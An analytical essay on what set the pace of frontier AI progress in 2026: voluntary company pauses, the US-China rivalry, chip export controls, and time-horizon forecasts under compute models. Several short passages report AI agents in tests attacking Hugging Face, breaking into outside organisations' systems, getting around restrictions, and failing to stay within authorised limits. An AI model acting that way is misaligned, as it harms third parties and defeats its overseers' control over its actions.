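Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, had committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. According to Semafor and Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had similarly reserved the right in April 2025 to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies thus made their caution depend partly on their rivals, which is stronger evidence of competitive pressure than a general remark about a race.

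Yet Anthropic was holding back a model at the time. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had kept Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March and Meta released Muse Spark in April. Anthropic was still slightly ahead on the public index in June, so its competitors had used the time to narrow a gap that outsiders could not see.

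### The employees' statement

In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways to slow automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement says that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop alone.

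These people know their companies' plans, so their view of the cause deserves some weight. But they describe pressure that stops a company from slowing down, and do not estimate how much slower it would go without that pressure. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports critics' objection that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Zvi Mowshowitz replied, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the signatories wanted to prepare the means for a coordinated slowdown and had not called for one yet. Releases continued, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the same month.

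### The first pauses

The first pauses followed an accident in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

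Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation among AI companies to a caution flag in motor racing, but without a formal agreement not to overtake. Elon Musk's xAI still released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Astra's score on the Epoch index almost exactly matched the previous trend.

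The pauses were probably too short and too recent to affect that score. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress adds about half a point, and OpenAI had done most of the work on Astra before August. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step but frontier AI development needed a predictable pace that others could verify.

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations says the companies see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off slowing down together but nobody wants to do it alone. In the strict version of that game, each player does best by carrying on, no matter what the other does. The summer pauses do not fit the strict version, because two close competitors stopped some of their work without any agreement. They probably had their own reasons to stop. A company whose agents attack other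 businesses can be sued, regulated or embarrassed, even if its rivals are making progress.

### The autumn slowdown

On 11 September, Siddiqui relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with staff and wanted rivals to take part. The next day, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the part of the proposal that did not directly limit its speed.

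Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. He wrote that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump refused to back a general slowdown.

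OpenAI then did more than its rivals. By 25 September, after further incidents in which its agents got around restrictions, it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. A few days later, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it had made such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

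OpenAI gave up a planned release of a flagship model while its closest competitor kept going, which is the clearest evidence against the view that competition leaves companies no choice. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. But OpenAI did not stay behind for long. By late November it had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*.

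Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but it had even less visible effect on releases. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast the companies may develop models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Google released Gemini Neon the same month.

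A company's releases can make its research seem faster or slower than it is. Parekh (2026) relays an Axios report in which more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. A company can therefore release less while its research continues at full speed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that METR was documenting Anthropic's doubled pace when Amodei published his essay.

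### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a slowdown in training itself. Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its parameters. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wanted Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

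*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly as long as the median model stayed at the top, which supports him to some extent. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, a six-week pause would set a company back about 1.6 points on the index. The actual loss is probably lower, because smaller research projects continued during the pause (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026).

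Amodei also acknowledged that when Anthropic is ahead, it "also accelerates the field". This admission is more persuasive than complaints about other companies' haste because he has little to gain from it. OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared limits on how capable AI may become but says "competition drives progress". Neither company estimated the size of this effect.

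### Do the leaders gain from a slowdown?

Many critics think these calls serve the companies that make them, because limits on speed could preserve the leaders' position. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote in response to Amodei's September essay that a few powerful companies in one country would be setting the rules. He also objected to exempting them from antitrust law, as AP reports. Others saw the calls as marketing for Anthropic's initial public offering, a reading that Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, places at one end of a wide range. The offering raised $81.3 billion, and the shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Anthropic publicised the six-week delay.

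Tech Trenches makes the most specific case. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start. Anthropic had already listed the delay as a business risk in October, in the document it filed before selling shares. The products that bring in money arrived on schedule. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay became news, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

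Some of these criticisms have a reasonable reply. A false statement to investors carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic has also transferred dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. The September calls for a slowdown were not simply good for business, since AI companies' shares fell afterward and OpenAI postponed its share sale, citing safety. Embedded evaluators could check the dates in future if the companies let them publish their findings.

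Even if the motives are commercial, calls for a joint slowdown would still be some evidence of racing. Companies that agree to slow down together save money only if competition was making them spend more, or move sooner, than they would have chosen on their own. So if the leaders want a cartel, they presumably feel competitive pressure. The exception would be rules that mainly burden smaller companies, which the leaders could want even if no rival had ever made them hurry.

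## How much speed does the rivalry between the United States and China add?

American companies could agree to slow down, but the agreement would not bind their Chinese competitors. The rivalry might also speed up AI more directly. A government that fears falling behind can spend public money on AI, or let companies build faster by easing rules and approving power supplies and buildings sooner. A foreign competitor close behind can also put pressure on companies without any government's help.

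### Public money

Private companies in the United States spend far more on AI than the government does. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The contracts total at most $800 million, or 0.2 percent of the $410 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta invested that year.

A tax law that Congress passed in July 2025 was probably worth more. It lets companies deduct the full price of chips in the first year instead of over several years, which saves roughly 2 percent of the price at a 7 percent interest rate. But the law covers most business equipment, so China was hardly the reason for it. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building human-level AI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, but Congress did not fund one over the next year.

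The Chinese state pays for a much larger share. Bank of America forecast in June 2025 that China's capital spending on AI would reach $84 billion to $98 billion that year, with up to $56 billion from the government and about $24 billion from the big internet companies.

Stanford University's AI Index put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025 (Caixin Global, 2026). That was about 23 times the Chinese figure, but The Next Web (2026) says the gap may be less dramatic than it appears. One reason is that private investment excludes most of the Chinese state's money. Bank of America forecast that the four American companies would outspend all of China only four- or fivefold.

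Public money therefore mainly affects how close China stays to the United States. It pays for little of the computing power behind the leading models, which are American, so it can speed up progress at the frontier only indirectly, by giving American companies a stronger competitor.

### Permission

President Trump's administration has often cited China as its reason for removing obstacles. In July 2025 it released an AI plan called "Winning the Race", and the same day Trump signed an order to speed up federal approval of data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of power.

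The lighter rules probably made little difference at first, because there were few rules to lift. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI in January 2025, but that order only required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, not to limit them. The Senate was less willing to deregulate, voting 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

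Building data centres faster could matter more. Suppose quicker approvals brought every new one into use six months earlier. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, each new capability would arrive about three and a half months sooner (6 × log 5 / log 15). This is a one-off gain, and it assumes approvals are the main obstacle, rather than shortages of chips or gas turbines. Some of the gain would have happened without the rivalry, since AI companies lobby for faster approvals anyway and Trump dislikes regulation in general.

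China has reduced only some of the obstacles to AI development. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, which need more power than Nvidia's for the same work. Developers must still pass a government security review before they offer a chatbot to the public.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

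Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. These figures run only to December 2025, when leading Chinese models scored about 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. OpenAI's o3 had passed 145 in April, eight months earlier.

Most tests in 2026 showed a similar gap. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. It later found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was available by mid-July, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) cited an Epoch AI estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

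Stanford's AI Index, by contrast, concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). The index has usually taken this figure from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. If two models have ratings near 1,500, a 2.7 percent difference is about 40 points, which means the stronger model wins about 56 percent of the votes. Voters may see little difference between two models on everyday questions even when one is much better at hard ones.

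Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, shows how much the gap between American and Chinese models depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena. It beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* But government testers found it significantly weaker than the best recent models at cybersecurity, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

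### Does a competitor seven months behind add pressure?

A seven-month gap is long in this industry. Since early 2024, the median top-ranked model has held first place for about seven weeks, so a leading American company that slowed down would normally lose its place to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. Patent-race theory also predicts that firms push each other hardest when they are nearly level. China therefore probably adds little to the leader's pace while several American companies are competing closely.

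Chinese companies also compete on price, which the gap in capability does not capture. Fortune (2026) describes Chinese models as competitive with American ones and far cheaper. Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking and cost 40 percent less. Cheap competitors give American companies a reason to stay clearly ahead, since customers will pay extra only for a better model. But they also reduce the profits that pay for new chips, so price competition could speed up or slow down progress overall.

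American companies have reacted to Chinese models. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, after Chinese developers had come to dominate that market. The larger of the two scored 139.6 on Epoch AI's index, about 10 points below GPT-5, which came out the same week, so the release did not advance the frontier.

### Export controls as a test of compute

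The United States has tried to slow China's AI progress by restricting its access to chips. If compute produces most of the gains in AI, the restrictions should have left Chinese models further and further behind.

Washington first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version for China with slower connections between chips, and DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 of them. In 2023 Washington banned that chip too and stopped Chinese companies from ordering through foreign affiliates. Many then rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, especially in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

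Chinese developers say the shortage of computing power hurts them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20 percent. He said that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

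Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixteenth of its estimate for GPT-5. If Moonshot and OpenAI had equally good methods, and effective compute grew 15-fold a year, this shortage would put Moonshot about a year behind. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, effective compute grows 50-fold a year and the delay falls to about eight and a half months. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145, which o3 had passed seven months earlier.

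The rough agreement supports the view that compute matters, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. In the same data, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 19 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the training compute, which shows how much methods matter too.

The gap between US and Chinese models did not clearly widen between 2023 and the summer of 2026. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap for open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had shrunk to four to seven months, from six to ten at the start of 2025. Taken alone, this would count against the compute-first view, since years of restrictions had not widened the gap.

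### Leaks in the test

The controls never cut China off completely, which makes the result hard to interpret. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. American authorities are investigating whether a former executive of a Singapore cloud company took part in a smuggling network, according to Enikos' *Κανγκ Γουέι*, which summarises a New York Times investigation.

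Renting chips overseas was legal for Chinese developers. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion piece, argues that Washington deliberately allowed this to keep them from buying Chinese chips. Washington also licenses sales of Nvidia's second-tier H200, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" for it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Part of China's chip shortage is therefore its own choice, as it tries to build up its chip industry.

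Distillation also lets Chinese developers benefit from the compute that went into American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this. In September, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with Claude. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's design.

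In November 2026 Washington tried to stop the rentals. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, data centres outside the United States now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold of roughly 750 H100 chips. Those that already had Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Washington also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American companies.

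The threshold still allows substantial training runs. At 40 percent of full speed, 750 H100s would need a little over four months to perform the 3.4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3. They would need about seven years to match the estimate for GPT-5.

Chinese developers were already reporting delays by late November. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month, but a source told Reuters that it could be delayed until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major models could double from six months to a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models about three times its size. If that is true, better design is making up for some of the missing chips.

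The leaderboards are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index in November, compared with 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Artificial Analysis had just changed its method. The new rule also cannot have caused the gap, because it was only days old and companies had already trained the models.

American companies also got better at blocking distillation in the same months, so it is hard to tell what is causing the delays. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution distinguishes the two causes by their effects in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects the loss of distillation to slow updates to existing models, because it affects post-training, and the loss of overseas chips to slow new flagships, which need large pre-training runs.

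Chinese chips are far behind, but they could eventually fill the gap. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second at low precision, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform 5 × 10^16, or 25 times as many. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

### Is there a race between states?

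Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of the Chinese government racing to build superintelligence. He warned that American talk of such a race could help to start one and make it harder to regulate companies or cooperate on safety.

Chinese policy partly supports his view. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely the country uses AI, but none for building the world's most capable model. JPMorganChase likewise contrasts an American strategy focused on the frontier with a Chinese one focused on rapid adoption, cheap "good enough" models and exports. If the Chinese government expected the first superintelligence to decide everything, it would also probably want every H200 it could buy.

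But China's companies are more ambitious than its adoption targets suggest. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is human-level AI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the commission that had proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, argues that China's open models give it another route to leadership in AI, because wide use helps developers improve them. The two countries also compete over military uses of AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can make decisions faster than their enemies.

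The rivalry is real, even if the two governments are not racing towards the same goal. American beliefs about China affect the speed of frontier AI progress more than China's actual intentions do, because American companies build the leading models. If Washington approves data centres faster because it wrongly thinks China is about to build superintelligence, the data centres still open sooner. China's intentions matter much more for what would happen if the United States slowed down.

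### The slowdown debate

That question came up in September 2026, when Amodei proposed that companies pace their progress. Trump refused. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world, and the Chinese government dismissed the calls for pacing as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook".

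Trump's worry is reasonable for a long pause but not for a short one. The 60- to 90-day delay that Amodei later asked Congress to require would use up less than half of a seven-month lead, even if Chinese developers kept going at full speed. A one-year pause would use up all of it. In practice the lead would probably shrink more slowly, because Chinese developers are short of chips and some of them learn from American models, which would give them less to copy if those models stopped improving.

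The rivalry may add more speed by blocking a slowdown than in any other way, including through subsidies or permits. It is hard to be sure, because Trump had other reasons to refuse mandatory limits. He blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI, and in November he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it. He might have rejected such limits even if China had no AI industry.

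The two governments agreed to talk about AI, but the aims Bessent listed for the talks do not include limiting the pace of development. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent later said the dialogue aims to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

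Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule on overseas data centres took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". It did not appear in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. The dispute over chips was still unresolved, and they expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

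## Can the arrival of future capabilities be predicted from these drivers?

Developers order chips and plan data centres years ahead. If capability follows the inputs they buy, a forecaster who knows their plans can estimate when models will reach a given level. But if the next advance depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, the forecaster can learn very little from those plans about when it will come, and can only guess how likely researchers are to find the idea in any given year.

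### Waiting for an idea

Suppose researchers find the missing idea at a steady rate of 10 percent a year. The probability that they still lack it after T years is

P = e^(−0.1 × T)

At a rate of 0.1 per year, the median wait for the idea is ln 2 / 0.1, or about 7 years. The researchers have a 5 percent chance of finding it within 6 months and a 5 percent chance of still looking after 30 years, so the 90 percent range runs from 6 months to 30 years. If ten years pass without success and the rate stays the same, the median wait is another 7 years and the 90 percent range is just as wide.

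Nobody knows the rate either. At 5 percent a year the median wait is 14 years, and at 20 percent it is 3.5 years. If the capability needs two such ideas, and researchers can look for the second only after finding the first, the median at 10 percent rises to about 17 years.

Forecasts based on inputs can be much more precise. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a capability that needs 225 times today's effective compute will arrive in two years. Even if growth could be anywhere from 10-fold to 20-fold a year, the forecast would be 1.8 to 2.4 years. The hard part is knowing whether the capability needs 10 times, 225 times or a million times today's effective compute.

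### Loss, test scores and useful work

For loss, developers can work out the requirement well in advance. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, describes the best-known case. Its researchers trained a series of small models with the same methods and fitted the curve

L(C) = a × C^b + c

where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The researchers made their prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and the final loss, measured on a body of OpenAI's own code, matched it closely.

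OpenAI had more trouble predicting what GPT-4 could do. It extrapolated GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the hardest problems, and its predictions were accurate for most of the rest, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. Another test checks whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and answered nearly everything correctly.

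Later steps are harder to predict because loss reflects less of what makes a model good. It measures the results of pre-training, but much of the recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning, for which companies have published few comparable curves. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pre-trained models had improved over time. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly as if the model were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. Perplexity alone doesn't show whether a model can run an experiment or fix a bug.

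Test scores are closer to what people care about, but the tests forecasters need often don't exist yet. In May 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out that nobody could forecast benchmark scores for the models of 2027, because nobody had yet written tests hard enough to challenge them. Trends on one test are also of little help in predicting results on the next. Someone watching speech recognition improve in 2013 could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

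Useful work is the hardest to predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often the company's coding agents complete its researchers' real tasks without help. From March to October, success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent. The agents' 50 percent time horizon on this work would therefore be a few hours at most, while the latest models' horizon on METR's tests is about a working week. Success also depended heavily on the type of task, with agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

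The gap is wider at higher reliability. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, models reach an 80 percent success rate only on real research tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. These figures are adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Task lengths extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 to 41 times as long.

Progress on real work still looks rapid at lower success rates. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent, which was higher than their March rate on tasks half as long. At that level of success, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, assuming that researchers gave them similar work in both months.

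### From half a day to a month

Forecasters use the time horizon more than any other measure. A common milestone is a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports METR's original calculation that models would reach a one-month time horizon between late 2028 and early 2031 if the trend continued.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. A working month (167 hours) is about 14 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, it would reach a working month in about 11 months, in January 2027. If it doubled every 207 days, close to the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, it would take about 26 months, until April 2028.

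The starting point is just as uncertain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The table shows how long it would take to reach a working month from each end of that interval.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 207 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 15 months | 34 months |
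| 12 hours | 11 months | 26 months |
| 66 hours | 4 months | 9 months |

The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. Of the 228 tasks in its suite, 31 took people at least eight hours, and METR (2026) says that none took more than 30. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the data cannot show where its limit lies. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The forecast also depends on the choice of curve, since other reasonable curves lower the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent, which would add two months at the faster pace and four at the slower one.

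METR's November update, which uses longer tasks, allows a rough check. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. OpenAI began releasing Astra about seven months after Opus 4.6 came out. By then, the horizon would have reached 63 hours if it doubled every 89 days, or 24 hours if it doubled every 207 days. A 40-hour week is about midway between them on a logarithmic scale, although the horizons for Opus 4.6 and Astra come from different sets of tasks. At the new pace, models would reach a working month after another 2.1 doublings, in about April 2027, well over a year before the earliest date in METR's original forecast.

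Even then, they would reach it only on the kind of work METR tests. METR found that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Closing that gap takes 5 to 7 doublings, or about 16 to 20 months at 89 days per doubling.

All these calculations also assume that the doubling time stays the same. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But Epoch AI's later comparison of curves did not rule out acceleration.

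Curves that nearly agree at first can diverge enormously later. Suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours and first doubles in 120 days. If every doubling takes that long, the horizon reaches a working month after 456 days. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, it gets there after 396 days, two months sooner. By day 1,200, the steady curve reaches about six working years, while the accelerating one grows without bound as that day approaches.

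In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd explains that many people expect an acceleration because they think a model that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. One of his readers replied that a junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily run a large project for years.

### What a slowdown in compute would do

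Developers may not be able to keep buying compute at the present rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later various milestones would arrive if growth in compute slowed.

In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods. Researchers improve A by running experiments:

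dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute they use for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows steadily, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times E's. If A grew any faster, the extra experiments couldn't make up for how quickly ideas were getting harder to find, and A's growth would slow again.

If compute for training and compute for experiments both grow at a rate g, then

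growth of the time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. This gives a simple rule of proportion: if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. With the paper's estimates of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, the multiplier is about 0.89, so the horizon grows nearly as fast as compute.

The rule works only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share methods but differ in size, so A hardly changes. Over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, a single value of γ explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after they corrected for how the developers divided compute between model size and data. The largest models did slightly worse than the rule predicts, which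 may be a sign of diminishing returns.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, published by The Information, and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at their 2018 to 2025 rate. On these projections, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The length of task that models can complete with 50 percent success then reaches a working month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent success, the delay is seven years.

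A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because each remaining doubling takes longer. If the doubling time increases from 7 months to 14, a milestone two doublings away comes 14 months late, and one six doublings away comes 42 months late.

A slowdown therefore matters less if progress is faster before it begins. The paper's seven-month doubling trend implies that models would complete tasks that take a person a working week in about 2028, but METR's latest results suggest that they did so in 2026, before the projected slowdown. Diminishing returns would make a slowdown matter more. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, the delay in reaching working-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

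### Does research depend on compute?

The rule of proportion treats compute as the only limit on research. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by adding human researchers to the model. With labour accounting for about two-thirds of the research input, and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

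AI systems can also do research, and the amount they do could grow much faster than a company's staff. If the effective workforce tripled each year and compute had been growing fivefold, the same formula gives a slowdown of about 38 percent. The model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say the model would stop being accurate if such a process began.

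METR's assessment of Anthropic is a difficult case for the rule, because the company's progress nearly doubled in pace while its training compute grew no faster than before. But the rule covers all research compute, and Anthropic may have increased its compute for experiments faster than its compute for training runs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. They left open how much of the acceleration came from AI.

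Compute also doesn't seem to be the only constraint on OpenAI's researchers. The company asked them what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and it reports median answers of 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of their team's staff. Hypothetical answers are weak evidence, but a team limited only by compute would be unlikely to offer nearly a third of it for help with its work.

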